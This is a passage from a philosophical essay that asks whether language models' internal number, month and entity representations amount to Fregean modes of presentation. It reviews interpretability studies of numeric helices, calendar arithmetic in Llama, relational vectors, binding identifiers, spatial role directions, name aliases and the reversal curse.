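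The two accounts are closer than they seem. They agree about the units digit, which the helix represents with its circle of period 10. For the tens digit, Levy and Geva's circle would put all the numbers from 40 to 49 at 144 degrees, while the helix spreads them from 144 to 176.4 degrees. But if we turn the helix's large circle back by 16.2 degrees, every number is closest to the angle for its own tens digit. A probe for tens digits could therefore succeed on a network that has only the helix. The failure of the single circle doesn't count against the helix either, because neighbouring numbers on a circle of 2,000 are only 0.18 degrees apart.

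A better test would compare 39, 40 and 49. The tens-digit circle and the helix are both decimal codes, but the circle puts 40 and 49 at the same point, well away from 39, while the helix puts 39 right next to 40. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results slightly favour the helix. They fitted the circle of period 100 without any numbers ending in 3, and 93 still landed between 89 and 95. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that a version of Gemma 2 2B arranges the answers to three-digit sums in a circle by their hundreds digit, but a smooth circle of period 1,000 would look much the same.

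### Numerals as modes of presentation

Numerals present numbers in different ways, and the philosopher Saul Kripke thought some do so more directly than others. He called a term a buck-stopper if hearing it leaves no further question of which number it stands for. If we tell you that the answer is the product of six and seven, you can sensibly ask which number that is, but not if we say 42. Heylen's *The epistemic significance of numerals* gives an example from the philosopher Ackerman. John, who has heard that there are perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, can believe that the smallest perfect number is perfect without believing this of any particular number. If he believes that six is perfect, he does believe it of a particular number.

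In *Wittgenstein, Russell, and Our Concept of the Natural Numbers*, Kripke holds that our buck-stoppers are decimal numerals and the matching number words, and that a proper notation should be "structurally revelatory". *Toward a Kripkean Concept of Number* (Marshall, 2016) discusses Kripke's further theory that numbers themselves have structural features of the numeral systems that represent them. In *On the Buck-Stopping Identification of Numbers*, Kim (2021) replies that explaining buck-stopping by the structure a notation reveals has counterintuitive consequences.

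Whether a term stops the buck depends on the thinker and the number. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, point out that a row of strokes works up to about four. In Roman numerals, 52⁴ would begin with 7,311 Ms, and anyone could reasonably ask which number that was. Long decimals fail too, since few people can take in a 37-digit numeral without grouping or counting the digits. Ackerman accepts binary and Roman numerals as buck-stoppers and thinks preferring decimals is open to a charge of ethnocentrism. The charge seems fair if Kripke's claim is about every possible thinker, but less so if it is about people who grew up with decimals.

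| Notation | Numeral for 42 | Structure | Easy to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 42 | 4 × 10 + 2 | Last digit, parity, rough size |
| Binary | 101010 | 32 + 8 + 2 | Parity, divisibility by 4 or 8, rough size |
| Roman | XLII | (50 − 10) + 2 | Tens and units, but not size from length |

These differences can affect what somebody believes. A person who reads binary slowly might be sure that 42 is greater than 40 but, before working out what 101010 stands for, deny that 101010 is greater than 40. This meets Frege's constraint, so the two numerals give this person two modes of presentation of one number.

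The helix makes mostly the same properties of a number easy to extract as a decimal numeral does. A read-out can get the last digit from the circle of period 10 and rough size from the line. It can get parity from a single value, because cos(2π*a*/2) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The choice of periods affects which properties are easy to extract, as the choice of base does for a numeral. A helix with periods of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 would represent 42 just as accurately, but it would make divisibility by 4 easy to extract and the last decimal digit hard.

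Primality is hard to read from either the helix or the numeral. All numbers ending in 1 have the same position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so a read-out can distinguish them only by the line and the circle of period 100. A weighted sum of the coordinates on these two can cross a threshold at most four times between 1 and 91. But primality changes six times over that range, because 11, 31, 41, 61 and 71 are prime and 1, 21, 51, 81 and 91 aren't, so no simple read-out of the helix could sort them correctly. Similarly, somebody looking at the numeral 91 can't immediately see that it is 7 × 13.

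There is therefore a decent case that the helix presents 42 much as the numeral "42" does, as a number in the low forties that ends in 2. The case has a gap, however, because we can also think of 42 in binary, but the formula gives each number only one position.

### Words, scripts and scientific notation

If a network sends "42" and "forty-two" to the same point on the helix, the helix can't distinguish two ways of thinking of 42. Some evidence suggests that numerals and number words share a code. Levy and Geva tested their digit probes on the words "zero" to "fifty", which they hadn't used in training, and accuracy peaked at 68.6% in layer 14. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained new wave-based probes on the words "one" to "ten", leaving out one word at a time, and the probes typically identified five to eight of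 the ten left-out words. This suggests that the words are arranged among themselves much as the numerals are, but not that they share directions with the numerals.

Scientific notation provides something closer to a Frege case. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Seven open models of about the same size as those above got 50–70% right, where guessing would get 50%. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models were always right. A model might therefore correctly rank 570 below 580 but rank 5.7 × 10² above it, treating the same number differently within one task.

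The activations contained the information needed. A linear probe at the end of the question identified the larger number at least 93% of the time, and a single direction gave the approximate size of numbers in both notations, with a typical error of 2.3%. But the notations don't share a code in any simple way. A probe fitted only to decimals did much worse on scientific notation, with an R² of 0.56, and one fitted only to scientific notation did even worse on decimals, with an R² of 0.34. Yuchi and colleagues note that they didn't test whether the models use the directions that the probes found.

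This is the closest example to a Frege case so far, but it isn't a clean one. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever the values were, so they weren't comparing the numbers. Models can also give the value of 5.7 × 10² when asked directly, so they fail to use an identity they can state, whereas Lois Lane would get the question about Clark Kent wrong. And since 5.7 × 10² is a small multiplication problem, some of the mistakes may just be bad arithmetic. Larger models did much better, with GPT-4.1 scoring 94%, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the average of the seven open models from 57% to 92%.

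*1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that models' accuracy drops substantially when the same problems use numerals or formats that are rare in training data. Worked examples or an explicit key to the numerals greatly narrowed the gap. The key might help by connecting two ways the model already had of representing each number, as telling Lois that Clark Kent is Superman connects her two ways of thinking of him. But the model may not have known what the rarer numerals stood for, in which case they gave it no way of thinking of the number at all.

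Some differences of this kind also involve a change of referent. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) studied a tension between treating digits as a number and treating them as a string, using six models' judgements of the similarity between pairs of numbers. The string "911" and the number 911 are different things, so a model that treats them differently isn't treating one thing as two.

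### The helix and the four tests

The helix does best on sharing across models. Štefánik and colleagues compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, were the same in every model. Distances between numbers also matched better across models than distances between other tokens, though the Phi models were less well aligned. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) also examines how different language models learn similar number representations. However, Štefánik and colleagues studied only models trained mainly on English. They note that Chinese and Japanese often count in units of ten thousand, and leave open whether models trained mostly on those languages would encode numbers in the same way.

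The helix also does fairly well at fixing reference. Fodor thought the "spelling" of a mental symbol had nothing to do with what it stood for, but a number's position on the helix follows from its value by a rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and could use it to produce the right effects for the other 20%. A network with different later layers could use the same point for another number, but this is also true of decimal numerals, since "42" stands for 42 only among people who read it in base 10.

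There is strong evidence that how a model represents numbers affects its arithmetic. The helix is necessary for addition in GPT-J, and its circles help explain why some answers are off by ten. Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 30% of models' multiplication errors and 42% of their division errors by moving activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. But the effect test concerns the difference between two presentations of the same number, and these experiments all change which number the model represents or how accurately it represents it.

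The helix alone does not allow for plurality. Since *h*(*a*) depends only on *a*, a network that followed the formula exactly could never represent 42 in two ways. But real activations contain more than the formula describes. When GPT-J adds 27 and 15, the helices for 27, 15 and 42 together closely approximate the activation at the last token. For 30 + 12, the activation would instead contain the helices for 30, 12 and 42. So the model has different vectors for 42 as 27 + 15 and 42 as 30 + 12. On Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, though, the last layers mainly use the part for 42, and the rest has little effect on the answer.

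Scientific notation is more promising because the difference does affect the answer there. Following Millikan's account of recognition, researchers could teach a model a new fact about "570" and check whether it applies the fact to "5.7 × 10²". If it didn't, but could still say what each numeral stands for, bad arithmetic would be a much less plausible explanation for the failure.

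## One month encoded as a place on a circle and as a number

Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months on a circle, yet Feucht and colleagues found that it answers "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. August becomes 8, 8 + 6 gives 14, and 14 becomes February. So in answering a single question, the model seems to encode a month both as a place on a circle and as a number. If the number stands for the month, these would be two presentations of one referent inside one model.

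### From August to 14 to February

The model works through the question in four stages:

1. At the token "August", the activation marks a place on the circle of months.
2. At about layer 15, the model copies the offset, six, to the last token of the prompt. Information about the month arrives there slightly later.
3. In layer 18, the MLP adds the two numbers. The result is a set of Fourier features for 14, with periods that suit decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, and not the calendar's period of 12.
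4. Later layers turn 14 into February. A circle for the answer appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the third stage as adding separately on each circle, much as the Clock algorithm does. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 10 gives 4, and circles with longer periods distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

Feucht and colleagues asked similar questions about weekdays and about hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles.

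| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | All offsets | Sum within the first cycle | Sum beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 71% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns are evidence against rotation. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so a model that added months by rotation would be no more likely to err on four months after November than on four months after January. Llama made mistakes with months only when the answer passed December.

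### Evidence for the sum

Feucht and colleagues located each quantity with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a small set of directions in the activation until swapping their contents between two prompts changes the answer as predicted. For example, if the directions for the offset carry "six" in one prompt and "two" in another, swapping their contents should make the model answer a question about two months after April as if it were about six months after April. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of the month succeeded 93% of the time and swaps of the offset 98%, using eight directions for each. Just after it, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the result succeeded 85% of the time. So this MLP seems to combine the month and the offset into the result.

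They then swapped results between calendar questions and plain sums. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". It gave the predicted month about as often as it normally gets such questions right. In the other direction, moving the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer "14". Swaps in this direction produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that these higher answers occur because calendar sums are too small to need a hundreds digit. The swaps into plain sums never made the name of a month more likely. They also showed that the model distinguishes 9 from 21 at this stage, although both lead to September.

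The steering results are more mixed. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for Fourier features on plain addition only, then used them to set the sum in calendar questions to a number they chose. On average, the model's answers changed to match. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size, and steering largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

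The strongest evidence that the tasks share a mechanism comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, and on months from 81% to 37%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero left accuracy at 86% on addition and 78% on months. The 28 neurons may also explain how a model does the multiplication that adding angles requires, a question Kantamneni and Tegmark left open. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the activation. On calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28, one reading responds mainly to the month or hour and the other to the offset.

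This is consistent with the earlier experiments on circles. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token for the day, before any addition, and Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, after the circle for the answer had formed. The circle is absent only between those points, where the model does the arithmetic.

Other models may divide the computation differently. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, searched Qwen 2.5 7B separately for the neurons behind each of seven cyclic tasks, including months, weekdays and musical notes, and found few neurons in common. When they disabled one task's neurons, activations from another task could still repair it if both tasks called for the same shift, such as one step forward. On a scale where 1 means full repair, these transplants scored 0.65 higher than transplants from the same source task with a different shift.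 All the tasks had circular codes, so a shared shape alone can't explain the difference. However, they tested only shifts of one or two steps, which a model might handle without adding numbers.

There is some evidence that larger models also reuse general mechanisms for quantities. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B that estimates how many tokens remain before a target length. The model uses it for tasks as different as writing a sentence of exactly twelve words and formatting a table.

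### Reaching 30 but not June

A Frege case would show up as a failure to connect two codes, so the wrong answers matter most. Twenty months after October is June, because 20 + 10 = 30 and subtracting 24 leaves 6. Llama gets this question wrong, but when Feucht and colleagues moved its result into a plain addition problem, the model answered "30". Across all the month questions Llama got wrong, such swaps recovered the right sum 63% of the time. That is close to the rate for month questions in general, so most of the errors probably arise after the addition.

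Llama also makes more errors when it has to subtract more full years from the sum. It was right for every sum up to 12, for 68% of sums in the second cycle of 12 and for 31% in the third. When Feucht and colleagues took sums from plain addition prompts and inserted them into month questions, Llama failed in nearly the same pattern. Llama seems unable to reliably take the remainder after dividing by 12. When asked for such remainders directly, it does even worse than on calendar questions with sums in the same range.

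Another possibility is that the sum is too blurred for later layers to use. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) extended the month questions to sums of up to 96, and Llama got 36% of them right. They then trained a small adjustment to the model's weights that moved its codes for the month and the offset towards perfect circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Although this training never rewarded the right answer, it raised accuracy to 73%. Ordinary training on the answers raised it to 72%.

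Todd and colleagues' next experiment weakens this evidence that blurred numbers caused the errors. When they copied the improved positions on the circles for the month and the offset into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37%. The training must therefore also have helped in some other way. But they did not copy the positions on the circles for the sum, so a sharper code for 30 might still help the model reach June.

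The conversion might also start too late. Some questions need a middle fact before the model can find the answer, and *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that this fact generally appears at later layers when the model gets the answer wrong. One test is back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one to give the model more layers in which to use it. This often helps, but *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers a different explanation, that the early layers had recalled the needed facts too weakly and the copied activation made up for this. Back-patching the code for 30 would be a useful experiment, since Feucht and colleagues did not analyse the step from sum to month.

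On any of these explanations, if a model has 30 but doesn't reach June, that looks more like unfinished arithmetic than like Lois Lane's failure to recognise Clark Kent. *The Shape of Addition* suggests that models doing ordinary sums may also keep correct components internally while giving a wrong answer, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they think of one number in two ways.

A better candidate for a Frege case is the pair "one month after January" and "two months after December", which both describe February. The sum is 2 for the first and 14 for the second. Llama is reliable with sums like 2 and unreliable with sums past 12, so the choice of description affects how well the model does. It remains unclear whether the model's codes for 2 and 14 are themselves ways of thinking of February.

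### Whether 14 can stand for February

The main objection is that 14 is a number and February is a month. If the state at layer 18 refers to 14 and a later state refers to February, there are two referents, and the model has moved from one to the other. Similarly, someone who works out a date by turning August into 8 briefly thinks about a number, and nobody would call that number a way of thinking about a month.

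The experiments support this objection fairly well. The state has much the same effects whether it comes from a calendar question or from "6 + 8 =", and the same neurons produce it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that an internal state gets its content from the variable it realises in a causal model of the task. The causal model that Feucht and colleagues use has one variable for the sum and a separate one for the month given as the answer. By this standard, the state at layer 18 represents 14.

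*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also requires that a state be able to misrepresent, which suggests asking what would count as an error here. Suppose that, for twenty months after October, layer 18 held the number 18 instead of 30. That would be the wrong sum but still a correct code for June, since 18 − 12 is also 6. When Todd and colleagues trained Llama only on the names of the right months, the sum's decimal circles became sharper, while circles with other periods barely changed. Training therefore improved the state as a code for the full sum, although changing it from 30 to 6 would have served the task just as well. This is only modest evidence that the state represents the number rather than the month, because improving an existing code may be easier than replacing it.

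Frances Egan has a general argument for the same conclusion. According to Egan (2018), computational theories take a system's states to "literally represent the arguments and values of the computed function". If the function is addition, the value is 14. As Matthen reports in *Representationalism Defended*, Egan also allows a cognitive content, which here could be February, but considers it a "gloss" that serves our explanatory purposes. So Egan could say that the state represents 14 mathematically and February for the purposes of the task. That wouldn't be enough for a mode of presentation, which has to explain what the system does, not just help us describe it. Matthen disagrees with this low view of cognitive content, and Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that computation and content may be more closely linked than Egan allows. If they are, the task could help settle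 what a state represents.

The best reply to the objection is an analogy with written dates. In "14/2", context makes the 2 stand for February, although the same numeral stands for a number in "2 + 2". Llama must also use context to keep track of whether a question is about months, because 14 has to become "February" in one question and "14:00" in another. The causal model that Feucht and colleagues use has a separate variable for this, with the value 12 for months and 7 for weekdays. Together, the sum and this variable pick out February, much as the phrase "month 14" could, even though "14" alone refers to a number.

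This reply also explains the swaps. Feucht and colleagues moved the directions for the sum into a plain addition prompt, but not whatever marked the question as one about months, so we would expect the model to answer "14" on either view.

The weekday results give the reply some further support. When Feucht and colleagues moved weekday results into plain sums, the answers came out four too high, as if Monday were 5. No common calendar numbers the days this way, so the numbers look like the model's own labels. But the evidence is messy, since steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the week.

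So the objection is less secure than the swaps make it seem. But the reply also has a weakness, because picking out a month is not obviously the same as representing it. Someone who writes "6 × 7" has written an expression for 42, while someone who is about to multiply 6 and 7 has what they need to work out 42 but hasn't yet thought of it. The question is which of these Llama resembles at layer 18.

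Counting from this January, month 2 is this year's February and month 14 is next year's. If the model's sums work this way, 2 and 14 have different referents. They share a referent only if "February" means the month that recurs every year.

### An experiment to decide between them

The existing swaps test only whether the model prints a number or names a month, and the surrounding prompt largely determines which it does. A better experiment would teach the model a new use for the state at layer 18, within calendar questions, and then test how far that use extends. This design follows Millikan's idea that recognising sameness is a matter of what information one can combine.

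Researchers first need to find the model's later code for the month, the directions after layer 18 that treat sums of 2, 14 and 26 alike but distinguish 14 from 15. They should choose these directions by their effect on answers rather than with a probe. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) show why in *When and How Long?*. They asked Gemma 2 2B how many days lie between two dates, and a circular probe recovered the day of the year almost perfectly from its activations. Removing the probe's directions reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, whereas removing four directions chosen for their effect on the answer reduced it from 42% to zero.

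The experiment itself would then have three steps:

1. Train Llama to answer "Which annual fair takes place six months after August?" with "the copper fair", along with other questions whose sum is 14. Teach it a different fair for each of several other sums, such as the salt fair for 15, but none for 2.
2. During this training, change only the layers after 18, and hold the later code for the month at its average value. The model can then link the copper fair to its state for 14, but not to its later code for February.
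3. Restore the later code and ask new questions.

| New question | If the state is about 14 | If the state is about February |
|---|---|---|
| Which annual fair takes place seven months after July? | Copper | Copper |
| Which annual fair has the number 6 + 8? | Copper | A guess |
| Six months after August is the same month as one month after January. Which annual fair takes place one month after January? | A guess | Copper |

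The question about July only checks that the training worked, since its sum is also 14. The other two questions distinguish the views. If the state is about the number, the model has in effect learned that the copper fair goes with 14. This should carry over to 6 + 8 outside the calendar but not to one month after January, because learning that two descriptions pick out the same month doesn't make 2 equal to 14. If the state is a way of thinking of February, the model shouldn't connect a plain 14 with the fair. But the sentence about the two descriptions should make what the model learned under one description available under the other, as "Clark Kent is Superman" would for Lois.

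Each of these questions needs a control. For the plain sum, the model should also answer "6 + 9" with the salt fair, which would rule out a general tendency to say "copper". Desai and Pendharkar's transplants with the wrong shift serve the same purpose. Some learning might also carry over between two uses of one code that differ in referent. Researchers could measure this by teaching the model a fact about May, the month, and then asking about a woman called May. Carry-over to 6 + 8 would favour the number only if it clearly exceeded the carry-over between the two Mays. For the last question, researchers could change "is the same month as" to "is not the same month as". If the model still answers "copper", it is only reacting to the mention of August.

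The model might also guess on both questions. In that case the fair would be tied only to calendar questions with a sum of 14, which wouldn't support either view. The most likely result is probably that the fair is tied to the number, given the shared neurons and how training sharpened the sums.

At layer 18, Llama would then only be doing a calculation that passes through a number, which is not a Frege case about February. The calculation could still matter to how the model presents the month. On Moschovakis's account, the sense of a description is the procedure for finding its referent. "One month after January" and "two months after December" call for different calculations, and Llama does one more reliably than the other. The two ways of arriving at February would then differ in the steps the model takes, and the circle would play no part in those steps until the model had the answer.

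## Names, descriptions and the relations between entities

Frege's puzzle was about an individual, the planet Venus, and individuals have no fixed place in an order as months and numbers do. A network can instead arrange their relations to other things, such as Paris's being the capital of France and the host of the 2024 Olympics. Individuals also have many names and descriptions, so they provide different expressions for one referent, which the circle and the helix mostly lacked.

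### Relations as offsets and matrices

The simplest way to represent a relation geometrically is as a constant offset, such as the same vector difference between each country and its capital. The best-known examples come from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" is close to "queen" minus "woman", though such patterns may only reflect which words occur together in text.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a more general form, in which a relation leads from *x* to *y* when

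*y* ≈ *Ax* + *b*,

where the matrix *A* and the vector *b* depend only on the relation. A constant offset is the special case in which *A* leaves every vector unchanged, and it is too simple for many relations. Millions of people are citizens of France. If a single offset led from each of them to France, they would all have to start at the same point, and the network couldn't tell them apart. A matrix can solve this by removing the differences between them. Symmetric relations are also a problem. If adding *b* to Ann's vector gives her sibling Ben's, and adding *b* to Ben's gives Ann's, then 2*b* = 0, so Ann and Ben have the same vector.

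Identity is symmetric, so a network with separate vectors for "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" couldn't use a constant offset to record that they are the same planet. It would have to use a matrix that exchanges the two vectors, or merge them.

An entity's position relative to others reflects all of its relations at once, so a single position can't distinguish between different ways of thinking of that entity. If the vector for Paris lies one "capital" offset away from the vector for France, this is a little like thinking of Paris as the capital of France. But "the host of the 2024 Olympics" is a different way of thinking of Paris, and it would lead to the same point. The offsets fit better as steps in a procedure. One procedure starts at France and another at the Olympics, much as Llama's two calculations for February started from different months. Whether the choice of procedure matters depends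 on whether any trace of it remains at the end.

### Identifiers

Offsets suit lasting facts, but a text can also introduce temporary ones, such as "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo". Adding the vectors for the four names would not record who is where, because the sum would be the same if Alice and Bob changed places. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models record these pairings with abstract identifiers. Paperno (2026) uses this example in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, a talk that applies Frege's distinction to work of this kind. The activations for "Alice" and "Paris" carry one identifier, and those for "Bob" and "Tokyo" carry another. When researchers swap the identifiers, the model places Alice in Tokyo.

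According to Wattenberg and Viégas, such vectors may encode information "not by value, but by reference". They work like cloakroom tickets, which match a coat to its owner without describing either. Bob's two concepts of Chomsky seemed to need arbitrary labels of this sort, since nothing else distinguished them.

Identifiers could give a network two encodings of one individual. Suppose a story introduces a jewel thief and a dentist, and reveals at the end that they are the same woman. Until then, a model might keep a separate identifier for each, so that what it read about the thief wouldn't affect its answers about the dentist. These identifiers would pass the tests of plurality and effect but do badly on reference-fixing and sharing, because the model assigns new ones in each text and they contain nothing about who the woman is. The example of Alice and Bob doesn't test any of this, since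 each person there has only one identifier.

Another mechanism would routinely produce two vectors for one thing. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a network has to distinguish a duck on a capybara from a capybara on a duck. It could use the sum *Ax* + *By*, where *A* marks the animal on top and *B* the one beneath. The duck then has two possible vectors, *Av*(duck) and *Bv*(duck). Wattenberg and Viégas call these "echo" vectors and suggest that they might affect the output differently. But the vectors differ in what they convey about where the duck is, and one can think of a duck in the same way wherever it is.

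### Position and role in a scene

Paperno's main example of Frege's distinction inside a network relies on a similar difference in role. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) studied vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, by asking them questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" The square is the target, the object the model is asked to locate, and the triangle is the reference object.

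The correct answer changes from "left" to "right" if the two shapes swap places in the picture. It also changes if the picture stays the same but the question asks where the triangle is relative to the square.

To find a code for position, Song and colleagues took the activation at each mention of a shape and subtracted the average activation for shapes of the same colour and form. They averaged the results separately for shapes on the left and shapes on the right. Adding the difference between these two averages at the two mentions should make the model treat the shapes as if they had swapped places, even though the picture and question are unchanged. The table gives the highest share of answers that flipped at any layer. The last column gives results for the vision-language model's base language model, run on its own with a description of the scene.

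| Model | Picture | Text description | Text, language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 93.8% | 87.0% | 65.1% |
| Pixtral | 87.5% | 82.3% | 46.4% |

Random directions of the same length had much weaker effects. The results with text show that the code doesn't depend on seeing the shapes.

To find the role direction, Song and colleagues compared the activation for a shape as the target with the activation for the same shape as the reference object. They averaged over two phrasings that mention the shapes in opposite orders, so the direction doesn't merely encode which shape comes first. Pushing the two shapes' activations towards each other's roles harmed the answers more than random changes did. Strengthening the roles raised the share of reversed pairs in which both answers were right. This held for all three models and all three kinds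 of input, including photographs of real objects, and in the best case the share rose from 50.0% to 58.8%.

Paperno interprets the position code as a property of the referent, because it changes with the scene but stays the same when the roles change. He interprets the role direction as a component of the sense, because it changes with the question but stays the same when the scene changes. The experiments are good evidence that the models hold these two kinds of information separately, but weaker evidence that the two kinds are reference and sense.

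One problem is that a referent is distinct from its properties. If the blue square moves to the right, the question is still about the same square. Steering its position changes what the model represents as true of the square, but doesn't explain what makes the activation stand for that square. The position code couldn't explain this anyway, because Song and colleagues removed the shape's identity when they constructed it.

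The role direction isn't a way of thinking of the square either, since the square is called "the blue square" in both questions. There is a better case that roles help to present the whole arrangement. "The square is left of the triangle" and "the triangle is right of the square" describe the same arrangement, and a model could in principle accept one and reject the other. On questions about photographs, LLaVA-1.6 got 89% of single questions right, but got both questions in a reversed pair right only 81% of the time. If its errors came from misreading pictures, it would usually have got both questions wrong together, and the second figure would be close to 89%. So many of the errors probably arise in handling the question. But a model can make such errors without having two ways of thinking of the arrangement, if it favours certain answers. Two of the language models that Song and colleagues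 tested almost always answered "left" or "above", so they got half of the single questions right and none of the pairs.

Paperno also proposes an experiment that would be closer to Frege's puzzle, because the referent would stay fixed while its description changed. The target would always be the same red circle in the same place, but the other shapes would vary, so that "the circle" would sometimes be enough to identify it and "the red circle" would sometimes be needed. Researchers could then look for the layer at which a model selects the object to mention and the layer at which it selects the description.

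### When the answer depends on the name

Researchers can also look for modes of presentation in behaviour alone, by asking a model for the same fact in two ways and comparing the answers. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, did this with GPT-3.5, a 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, using a method based on Frege's senses. The model itself translated or paraphrased each question, then answered both versions. Two wrong answers could still be consistent, as when it answered "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German but the right answer was Rabat. GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent, even about simple facts.

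Ohmer and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of understanding. Frege's account gives a reason to doubt this, since Lois Lane understands both of Superman's names and still gives different answers about him. In their test, GPT-3.5 wrote the second version of each question, and so had already treated the two versions as equivalent. This makes the test fair, but it also means that the model's inconsistency isn't a clear Frege case, because the model, unlike Lois, had already connected the two presentations.

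In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions, changing only the name in each. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. One model, Pythia-12B, gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but that of Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, as "actor". The models handled changes of spelling well, but aliases and abbreviations much less well. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) similarly reports that three models reliably matched slightly misspelled names of public figures to the right person.

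Nishida and colleagues then asked whether models learn facts separately for each name. If they did, accuracy should depend only on how often the name in the question occurs in the training text. For the ten models with public training data, accuracy also depended on how often the entity occurs under all its names, even after controlling for the frequency of the particular name. For names that serve as the titles of Wikipedia articles, the name's own frequency had almost no further effect. The correlations are small, at most about 0.2, but they suggest that facts learned under one name partly carry over to others. Millikan takes such carry-over to be the mark of recognising that two representations are of the same thing.

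The answers about Guetta are the closest result so far to Lois's case. But Lois has many beliefs about Clark Kent, whereas Pythia may never have learned who Jack Back is, and "actor" may have been a guess. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia directly whether two names belonged to the same entity, its answers were only modestly accurate. A convincing Frege case would need two names for one entity, where a model reliably gives conflicting answers depending on the name used and also denies that the names refer to the same entity. Nishida and colleagues' dataset would be a good place to look for such pairs.

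### Knowing a fact in one direction

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a more surprising effect of how a question presents its subject, the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer with A when asked about B. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of a model that has learned to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that this is a failure only when the reversed statement follows from the original, since "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B".

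The reversal curse still affects small models with ordinary training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Gemma 3 4B on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". The model scored close to zero when it had to supply the name from the description, although its training had included other facts in both directions. Accuracy rose to 45% when they hid parts of each sentence and trained the model to restore them, but fell back to zero if they never hid the name. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a smaller model's accuracy from near zero to about 50% by adding identity statements to its training data.

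Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined whether a successful model had learned a single representation of each fact. If it had, its activations for the two directions should be close together, or at least might differ by a constant offset. The activations were far apart, and the researchers found no such offset. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't tell apart the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to an unrelated one. So the model seems to have stored each fact twice, although a more complicated connection between the two remains possible.

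The reversal curse looks more like a problem of recall than a case of two entries serving as two modes of presentation. Language models can be much more flexible with information in the prompt than with the same information in their weights. The curse also affects facts that have nothing to do with naming an individual, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lois Lane's case is also different, because she would deny that Clark Kent is Superman, not just fail to come up with the name.

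Most of these models are small, and even the newest are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models were more consistent in several of the model families Nishida and colleagues tested, so these failure rates are a poor guide to current systems.

### Where different expressions converge

If a model treats two expressions as having the same referent, we might expect its activations for them to become similar at some layer. For names, this seems to happen early. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined five models and found that mentions of the same entity cluster together, separately from mentions of other entities. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall. A small number of directions in the early layers carried most of the relevant information.

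In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to an entity. For each of 200 popular entities, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and chose the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of these "entity cells" were in the first six of 28 layers. Reversing the effect of Barack Obama's cell reduced the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level but hardly changed its recall of facts about Trump.

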